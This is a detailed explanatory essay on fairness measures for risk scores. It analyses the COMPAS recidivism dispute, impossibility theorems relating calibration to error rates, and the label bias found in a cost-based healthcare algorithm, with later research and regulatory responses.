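ProPublica's technical reply was "Not so", because it had reported true and false positive rates. Its numbers were indeed those rates, and its methodology article describes them correctly. But in its more general reply to the company, ProPublica made the mistake it had denied. It wrote that 45% of "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, when 45% is the share of Black defendants who had not reoffended but were rated higher risk (805 of 1,795). Among Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% were misclassified. Northpointe was right about the wording of the news story, and its criticism also applies to this reply. The wording error does not change the disparity, since 44.9% and 23.5% are the correct false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

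### Calibration, score by score

Calibration across groups is a stricter version of Northpointe's argument because it requires the groups to have the same outcome rate at every score, not just on each side of one threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, checked this for about 5,000 of the Broward defendants. Among those who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, and the rates were also roughly equal at the other nine scores. Reoffending also rose with the score, from 22% of people with a 1 to 81% of those with a 10. Chouldechova plotted the same rates and likewise found that COMPAS adhered well to this condition.

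Flores and colleagues reported rearrest rates for each risk band, including those for the separate violence score:

| Risk band | Any new arrest, white | Any new arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

The general score comes close to calibration, particularly in the upper bands, but the violence score does less well. Flores and colleagues wrote that a higher rate of violent arrest among Black defendants is not a sign of a biased test, which is fair as a comment on the groups as a whole. But their standard was that a given score should correspond to the same arrest rate in each group, and a nine-point difference among people rated High is hard to reconcile with that standard.

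Flores and colleagues also tested calibration using a regression with rearrest as the outcome and the score as one of the inputs. If race still predicts rearrest among people with the same score, the score means something different in each group. Before they included the score, a Black defendant's odds of rearrest were 1.45 times those of a white defendant of the same age and sex. Adding the score reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. An extra point on the scale also did not add more risk in one group than in the other. They concluded that they had found no evidence of racial bias.

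Hamilton ran much the same test without age and sex and got a ratio of 1.14, which was only just significant. This version is more relevant to a judge who relies on the score alone, because it compares everyone with a given score. The effect is small. If 50% of white defendants with a given score reoffend, the ratio implies that about 53% of Black defendants with the same score do. Hamilton describes this result as test bias in favour of Black defendants.

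ProPublica's own survival model seemed to show a larger difference. High-rated white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of Low-rated white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups. Flores and colleagues objected that the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.0574), despite a sample of more than 10,000 people. The model's coefficients imply that Low-rated Black defendants reoffended at 1.32 times the rate of Low-rated white defendants, and High-rated Black defendants at 1.09 times the rate of High-rated white defendants. The ratio for Black defendants is lower because those rated Low reoffended at a higher rate than Low-rated white defendants, not because a High score exaggerated Black defendants' risk compared with white defendants'.

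This also undercuts the claim in ProPublica's technical reply that high-scoring Black defendants were less risky than comparable white defendants after correcting for age, sex and prior crimes. The regression ProPublica published with those corrections predicts the score, not rearrest. Flores and colleagues' models do predict rearrest, and they show no lower risk for Black defendants than for white defendants of the same age, sex and score.

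Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people, since Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, not for those awaiting trial. But Broward's sheriff was giving these scores to judges at pretrial hearings, so ProPublica limited its sample to pretrial defendants. An audit of how a county uses a tool has to test that use, even if the maker intended another, so the mismatch is a reason to criticize the county more than the audit.

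All these results use rearrest as the measure of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could lead to more arrests for the same behaviour. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

### The judge's question and the defendant's

Northpointe rejected false positive rates mainly because they "cannot be directly applied" when a judge or probation officer assesses someone. A false positive rate is calculated among people who did not reoffend, and the assessor doesn't yet know whether the person will reoffend. Predictive values start from the score, which the assessor does know. The argument is sound for that one decision, because knowing that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged does not help a judge assess a particular flagged defendant.

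ProPublica's general reply argued from the defendant's perspective. It quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still "could be biased" from a defendant's. Both perspectives concern the same 805 Black defendants, whom COMPAS flagged but who did not reoffend. They make up 37% of the Black defendants COMPAS flagged, which is the judge's risk of being wrong about a flagged person. They also make up 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, which is the risk of being wrongly flagged for someone in that group.

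Neither the defendant nor the judge can prove in advance whether the defendant will reoffend. But the county can review thousands of past cases, and a sheriff deciding whether to keep using a score has good reason to ask who is harmed by its mistakes. Northpointe's argument about the individual case does not apply to that decision.

ProPublica added a weaker argument in the same reply, that there were "too many people" in the Black high-risk group. COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants although only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants although 39% did. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) found both differences far too large to be chance, and traced them to roughly equal predictive values combined with unequal rearrest rates. Each difference is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the size of the group. The paper calls this comparison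 calibration, as Hamilton does, but it differs from the score-by-score test and depends heavily on the threshold. If only High scores count as flags, COMPAS flagged 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants, well below the rearrest rate in each group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues accepted Northpointe's standard in part. They thought it hard to call a score fair if a 7 meant something different for Black and white defendants, and they opposed giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants to equalize error rates. But they also took ProPublica's finding seriously. They suggested changing what follows from a high score, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, so that defendants wrongly flagged as high risk would not be kept in jail.

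## Why the measures disagree when outcome rates differ

Northpointe and ProPublica correctly calculated different fractions from the same counts. The fractions support different conclusions because the groups' base rates differ. In ProPublica's sample, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again within two years. Chouldechova used a single equation to show why a score with equal predictive values in two such groups will generally have unequal error rates. The equation applies to any system that flags people, whatever its inputs.

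### An equation linking the measures

In a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

- The system catches a share 1 − FNR of the pN people with the outcome, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) true positives.
- Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. At a predictive value of 75%, for example, there is one false positive for every three true positives.
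- Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The term p/(1 − p) is the base rate expressed as odds. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of these odds. Put into the equation, the Broward counts return the false positive rates that ProPublica reported:

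| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.9% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

To see how much the base rate matters, one can swap it between the groups and leave PPV and FNR alone:

| | With the white base rate | With the Black base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants' PPV and FNR | 27.5% | 44.9% |
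| White defendants' PPV and FNR | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| Gap in false positive rates | 4.0 points | 6.6 points |

Giving both groups the same base rate of reoffending removes 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates. Most of the rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. At a given predictive value, a system that flags more reoffenders also wrongly flags more people who don't reoffend.

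This does not show that base rates caused three quarters of the gap, because the swap assumes that PPV and FNR would stay the same if the base rate changed, and there is no reason why they should. The Black base rate would match the white one if 446 of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest had not been rearrested. If their scores were typical of reoffenders, COMPAS would already have flagged about 321 of them, and they would now count as false positives. The Black false positive rate would then rise to 50%, rather than fall to 27.5% as it does in the swap.

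The correction in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* lowered the base rate and the predictive value but hardly changed the false positive rate. How each measure changes depends on why the base rate changed, which the equation does not determine. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends stating causal assumptions alongside comparisons between groups, partly because equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities.

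Base rates also affect likelihood ratios, which ProPublica cited as independent of them. A likelihood ratio divides the odds of reoffending after a flag by the odds before it, so if flagged people in both groups reoffend equally often, the group with the lower base rate must have the higher ratio. With equal predictive values, the ratio for white defendants would have been 1.63 times the ratio for Black defendants, but it was actually 1.39 times. The difference between the two groups' ratios is therefore not independent evidence against the score.

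### Which equality to give up

Chouldechova lists three ways to tune a system when base rates differ. Each keeps two measures equal across groups and lets the third differ. In the table below, the values for white defendants are those observed, and the figure for Black defendants is calculated from the equation.

| Measures kept equal | Measure that diverges | Black defendants | White defendants |
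|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FPR | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
| PPV and FNR | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
| FPR and FNR | Positive predictive value | 70% | 59% |

Keeping both predictive values and false positive rates equal across groups would miss about two thirds of Black reoffenders, which Chouldechova calls a substantial drop in accuracy. Chouldechova suggests that allowing unequal predictive values may be best in some cases, and that a court could do this by setting a different threshold for each group. A flagged Black defendant would then be considerably more likely to reoffend than a flagged white defendant, so a judge could no longer treat the two flags as equivalent.

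A gap in false positive rates affects people even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, then among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

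### The same conflict for whole scores

Chouldechova's equation covers a flag at one threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
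- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores with more than two values. The theorem shows that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, assigning everyone the base rate as their score meets all three.

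The proof uses the fact that if a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Suppose two groups of 100 have base rates of 50% and 20%, and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both. In the first group, the scores must total 50. The 50 people with the outcome account for 30 of that, which leaves 20 for the other 50 people, an average of 0.4. In the second group, the scores must total 20. The 20 people with the outcome account for 12, which leaves 8 for the other 80 people, an average of 0.1. People without the outcome therefore score four times as high on average in the first group as in the second.

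In general, if y is the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, calibration requires that

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only when prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. The argument applies to scores from any source, including a judge's probability estimates. It also applies to COMPAS if one replaces each score from 1 to 10 with the share of people at that score who had a new arrest.

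Chouldechova's version has a further exception. If a system never flags anyone wrongly, both groups have a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, and they can also have equal false negative rates, even if the system misses many people. A risk score for human behaviour is unlikely to come close to either exception.

Conflicts of this kind predate the COMPAS dispute. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces them to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that they could not all hold at once. The paper's own theorem shows that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of group comparisons of a broad type and still fail another. This holds even when base rates are equal, so an auditor who finds parity on five measures has not shown that there would be parity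 on a sixth. The theorem does not establish whether the sixth difference would matter, and Matsui Smola and Smola leave that judgement to the people choosing the criteria.

### Infra-marginality

Base rates are only part of the explanation. Suppose a score states each person's risk correctly and a court flags everyone with a risk of 50% or more, whatever their group. Three invented groups of 100 people come out as follows:

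| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | 75 people at 60%, 25 at 20% | 25 people at 60%, 75 at 20% | 50 people at 90%, 50 at 10% |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 90% |

The court treats equally risky people alike in all three groups, yet a harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Error rates depend on how risk is spread across the whole group. Groups A and C have the same base rate, but the false positive rate is six times as high in A as in C because so many of A's members sit just above the threshold.

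*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality, a term from economic research on discrimination by human decision-makers. Testing whether a court holds two groups to the same standard requires looking at people near the decision threshold, or margin, but an error rate also counts people far from it. A higher false positive rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or has a larger share of high-risk members.

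Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model of violent rearrest to the Broward data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The model ranked the two groups about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but Black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate at a shared threshold. Poorer information about Black defendants therefore does not explain that gap. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the risk estimates for Black defendants less precise, their false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when their AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

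A false positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. If 50 such defendants joined group A, and none reoffended or was flagged, the group's false positive rate would drop from 60% to 30%, but the same 30 people would still be wrongly flagged.

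This shows that a gap can arise without unequal treatment, but not that the gap in Broward did. The spread of risk depends on which facts the developer uses in the score, and a developer can choose them badly. If the developer ignored whatever separates the people in group C with a 90% risk from those with a 10% risk, everyone in the group would score 50%. The score would be calibrated, but the court would flag all 50 harmless people. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that deliberately does something similar, judging applicants only by postcode so that it can refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Unequal error rates may be the only visible sign of such a choice.

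### How near to equal the measures can come

The theorems concern exact equality, which few auditors need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can meet all three conditions when the permitted differences are close to zero only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result leaves open what happens when auditors allow differences of a few percentage points. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *The Possibility of Fairness*, both in theory and on five real datasets. They found many models with similar false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. Such models were often easier to find when an institution could flag only a few people.

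Broward's base rates would also allow all three measures to differ by less than five points between the groups. If white defendants kept their observed figures, Black defendants could have a false positive rate of 28.4%, a false negative rate of 52.6% and a predictive value of 63.9%. But both error rates would then be higher for Black defendants, a consistent disadvantage that checking each measure against a five-point tolerance could miss. COMPAS ranks defendants about equally well within each group, so reaching these figures would require making its predictions for Black defendants less accurate.

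Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the least inequality possible when base rates differ. For a yes-or-no flag, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR), a measure of how informative the flag is. For Broward, this minimum is about 3.5 points. A flag with the white error rates for both groups would select 38% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The actual gaps were 24 points in selection rates and 21 points in false positive rates.

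Unequal base rates therefore forced a 21-point gap only in combination with a shared threshold and roughly equal predictive values. In experiments on COMPAS and two income datasets, Matsui Smola and Smola found that equalizing error rates exactly reduced predictive power only for the group that was easier to predict. Their method sets separate thresholds, partly at random, so people with the same score can get different decisions.

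*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the effect of separate thresholds with a calibrated score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the predictive values are 73.1% and 68.5%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to the first group's. But its predictive value falls to about 54% by Chouldechova's equation, so nearly half of the people flagged in that group would be false positives.

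Calibration at every score restricts error rates less than equal predictive values do. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when a calibrated score can give equal error rates at a single shared threshold, and built a method that achieved this for COMPAS. This does not contradict the theorems, because the average scores and the predictive values can still differ between the groups. The method may reduce accuracy, since it looks for the most accurate score among only those that give equal error rates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead builds decisions with equal predictive values. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the resulting gap in predictive values is at most twice the largest calibration error.

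Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how the two kinds of inequality trade off. They assume a score that is calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. They add up two quantities, giving more weight to scores and outcomes where there are many people and both groups are well represented:

- imbalance, the difference in average score between groups among people with the same outcome
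- miscalibration, the difference in outcome rates between groups among people with the same score

The total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. If the COMPAS flag is treated as a score with two values, imbalance makes up about 56% of the total in the Broward data and miscalibration about 44%. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move inequality between the two, while better predictions shrink the total. In the paper's experiments, many published fairness methods mostly moved inequality between the two, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. But the total can mislead because differences in opposite directions cancel.

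### Asking why the base rates differ

An auditor who finds unequal false positive rates can put the counts into Chouldechova's equation to calculate how large a gap equal predictive values would require. In Broward, they would require about 15 points of the 21-point gap if white defendants' figures stay as they are. This calculation doesn't explain the base rates, which are also measurements and have their own causes.

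One check is to compare defendants with similar records, whose base rates should be closer. Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few prior offences, including those charged only with misdemeanours. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge narrowed the gap but did not close it, much as in ProPublica's regression. Chouldechova did not report rearrest rates for each of these subgroups, so unequal base rates could still explain some of the remaining gap.

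The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people with no new arrest may therefore have reoffended. If 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended, and no Black defendants had reoffended without a new arrest, the two base rates would be equal. This assumption is extreme, but arrest records cannot show how much the two groups really differ in their chances of being caught.

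## Calibration against two outcomes: the healthcare algorithm

Auditors can check COMPAS only against arrests, but Obermeyer and colleagues could check the healthcare score against two outcomes. The hospital they worked with had records of what each patient's care cost and how ill the patient was. The score was close to calibrated across Black and white patients when checked against cost, but far from calibrated when checked against illness.

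### How the hospital used the score

The score helped to decide who joined a "high-risk care management" programme. Such programmes give patients with complex health problems a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. They are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

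This large academic hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from their records and considered whether they would benefit from enrolment. The software calculated scores from the age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs in the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race.

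The study covered insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Most appeared in more than one year, so the 6,079 Black patients supplied 11,929 patient-years of data and the 43,539 white patients supplied 88,080.

Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the common fairness measures conflict, and they chose calibration because it most closely matched how the hospital used the score. The hospital treated patients with the same score alike, so those patients should have had the same need for care, whatever their race. Calculating error rates would have required a yes-or-no record of who needed the programme, which hospitals do not keep.

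### The same score checked twice

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

An auditor with only the cost data would have approved the score. But the illness data show that Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had, on average, one more chronic condition than white patients with the same score.

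Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that differences of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. Black patients also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

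The programme could have distorted this comparison by improving the health of the high-scoring patients who joined. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind.

### Why cost understates illness

The developers trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Holding the specific conditions constant reduced the difference to $1,144, so part of the larger gap arose because Black and white patients had different illnesses.

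This is label bias, because the label, cost, measures illness less accurately in one group than in the other. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients. Even if the algorithm predicted cost perfectly, a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would both have a predicted cost of $6,000.

The problem does not show in the groups' average costs. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. They made nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients but fewer outpatient visits, and their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher for dialysis.

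Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to find transport, childcare or time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The hospital's data cannot separate these causes, but cost understates Black patients' illness whichever matters most.

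### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues compared white patients above a threshold with Black patients below it. They swapped a pair when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

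The simulation used patients' actual later conditions, which no algorithm can know in advance. It also moved people in only one direction, leaving out sick white patients below the threshold. Ranking all patients by number of conditions would have let some of them in and would probably have produced a Black share below 46.5%. The figure measures how unequal illness was around the threshold and is a poor guide to what a better algorithm would achieve. The algorithms that the same researchers trained produced Black shares far below it.

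### Changing the label

To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. None used race, and only the label differed. One algorithm predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and another predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows how much of each outcome was concentrated in the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

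| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. That group then accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the total costs, but its share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%. An insurer that runs the programme to prevent hospital stays would therefore lose very little by changing the label.

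The algorithm's maker repeated the main analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

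Some improvement was likely because the new label included health, which the test measured. The 84% also measures excess conditions across the whole dataset, not the number of Black patients who would gain a place. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence about the cause of the gap, because it changed only the model's label.

### What the doctors changed

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, since the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. In the end, 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with those whom other rules would have chosen for the same number of places:

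| Who gets the places | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

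Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, because by their own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (p = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than a random draw of patients with similar scores would have had.

This does not prove that the doctors chose badly, because enrolment also depended on a patient's clinic, on continuous insurance and on living outside a nursing home, and doctors may have preferred patients who seemed likely to take part. But their review barely changed the racial make-up that the score had set for the programme.

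### Is a count of conditions the right test?

The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so its scores should be tested against health. An insurer could object that cost is the right outcome because the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money was part of the aim.

A harder objection is that the programme should go to the people it would help most, who may not be the sickest. Someone with five stable conditions may gain less from it than someone with two uncontrolled ones. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and the audit relies on the same assumption. Avoidable cost may be a closer measure of benefit, because these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration. With avoidable cost as the label, Black patients made up 21.0% of the top group, compared with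 14.1% with total cost. A correction is therefore still needed if the programme targets benefit, though a smaller one.

A simple count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as kidney failure. In this sample, the thyroid condition was more common among white patients (9% against 5%), while kidney failure (7% against 3%) and complicated diabetes (7% against 2%) were more common among Black patients. Equal weights probably understated how much sicker the Black patients were.

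Diagnosis may be unequal too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of real differences in disease. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to underdiagnosis among people who receive poor care or struggle to get any. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger than the recorded gap of one condition. More frequent emergency visits could have had the opposite effect by giving doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. Blood tests, which depend much less on clinicians' judgement, also showed Black patients to be sicker, but results exist only for people who were tested.

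*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

- It must not depend on the training label or on the inputs used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

The count of chronic conditions meets these criteria only in part, since it relies on diagnoses that doctors record when patients seek care, and the algorithm uses the previous year's diagnoses as inputs. Blood pressure and blood sugar come closer to meeting them. If no available measure qualifies, *RISED* treats the result as diagnostic rather than as a failure, and tells the auditor to find a better measure.

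### Later work on label bias

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released synthetic data that imitate them. In several later studies, researchers used these data to examine what else an auditor could learn about the label.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, showed that an auditor who calibrates a model to the wrong outcome can widen a disparity. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. Around the 55th percentile, white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, which looked like a calibration problem. Adding race to the model fixed this but widened the gap in chronic conditions. Because Black patients cost less, the new model gave them lower scores for the same illness.

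Their theory also implies that a second outcome is useful only if it reflects health equally well in both groups, as they assumed the number of chronic conditions did. A gap in such an outcome is evidence of a gap in health. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that health is equal, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

A health system whose only outcome data is cost can still reduce the problem. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps predict future spending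 partly because it reflects access to care, which distorts cost as a measure of need.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for the patients whose illness the score misjudged. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories, without using race. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36. But the score understated illness by 0.78 conditions in a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. This group made up a third of the data. The score overstated illness in the four healthier groups.

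The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. They were more likely to be in the group whose illness it understated regardless of race (49% of Black patient-years against 33% of white ones). Within that group, it understated their illness by 0.61 conditions more than it did for white patients. Better predictions for very sick people would help with the first problem but might not fix the second.

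Modenesi and colleagues trained a model on chronic conditions and detected no racial gap within any group, though a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained. They also found that a model trained on cost overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which an audit of race alone would have missed. These results come from the synthetic data and may not hold exactly for the original patients.

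*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a way to compare possible labels before choosing one, using a measure based on how learnable each group's data are. The measure differed between Black and white patients classed as high-risk by predicted cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when patients were classed by predicted chronic conditions instead.

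### Regulators, vendors and health systems

The study did not name the product, but within days New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro and wrote to its owner, UnitedHealth Group. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identified the developer as Optum and quoted the letter as calling the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone intended them.

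Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the heads of major insurers, and California's attorney general later began investigating hospital algorithms, as InsuranceNewsNet reported.

More than four years after the study, its lead author, Obermeyer, told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. In his testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he urged public programmes such as Medicare to set conditions before paying for such tools. He said developers should not be able to sell a product that predicts cost as a predictor of "health needs", as many were doing. Buyers should also test a product's predictions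 on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Obermeyer has an interest here because he co-founded a company that offers such tests, though they are free.

These tests would not require access to a model's internals. A rule requiring developers to state what their product predicts would also help buyers explain any gap they found.

Hospitals also have written guidance. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and others, warns that many algorithms are "aimed at the wrong target" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers piloted on hospital readmission models, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Hospitals can ask this before they buy an algorithm, but the guidance does not require them to.

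### COMPAS has no second outcome

COMPAS did well on the equivalent of the cost check, because Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. The equivalent of the illness check would compare how many in each group committed new crimes, but nobody has that information.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, because social biases affect who gets arrested. The first claim rests on data, but the second is an inference about missing data. The direction of the bias may also depend on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely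 to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, however, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that incidents in police records led to an arrest more often, on average, when the offenders were white than when they were Black. Police records leave out unreported crimes, so this comparison is also incomplete.

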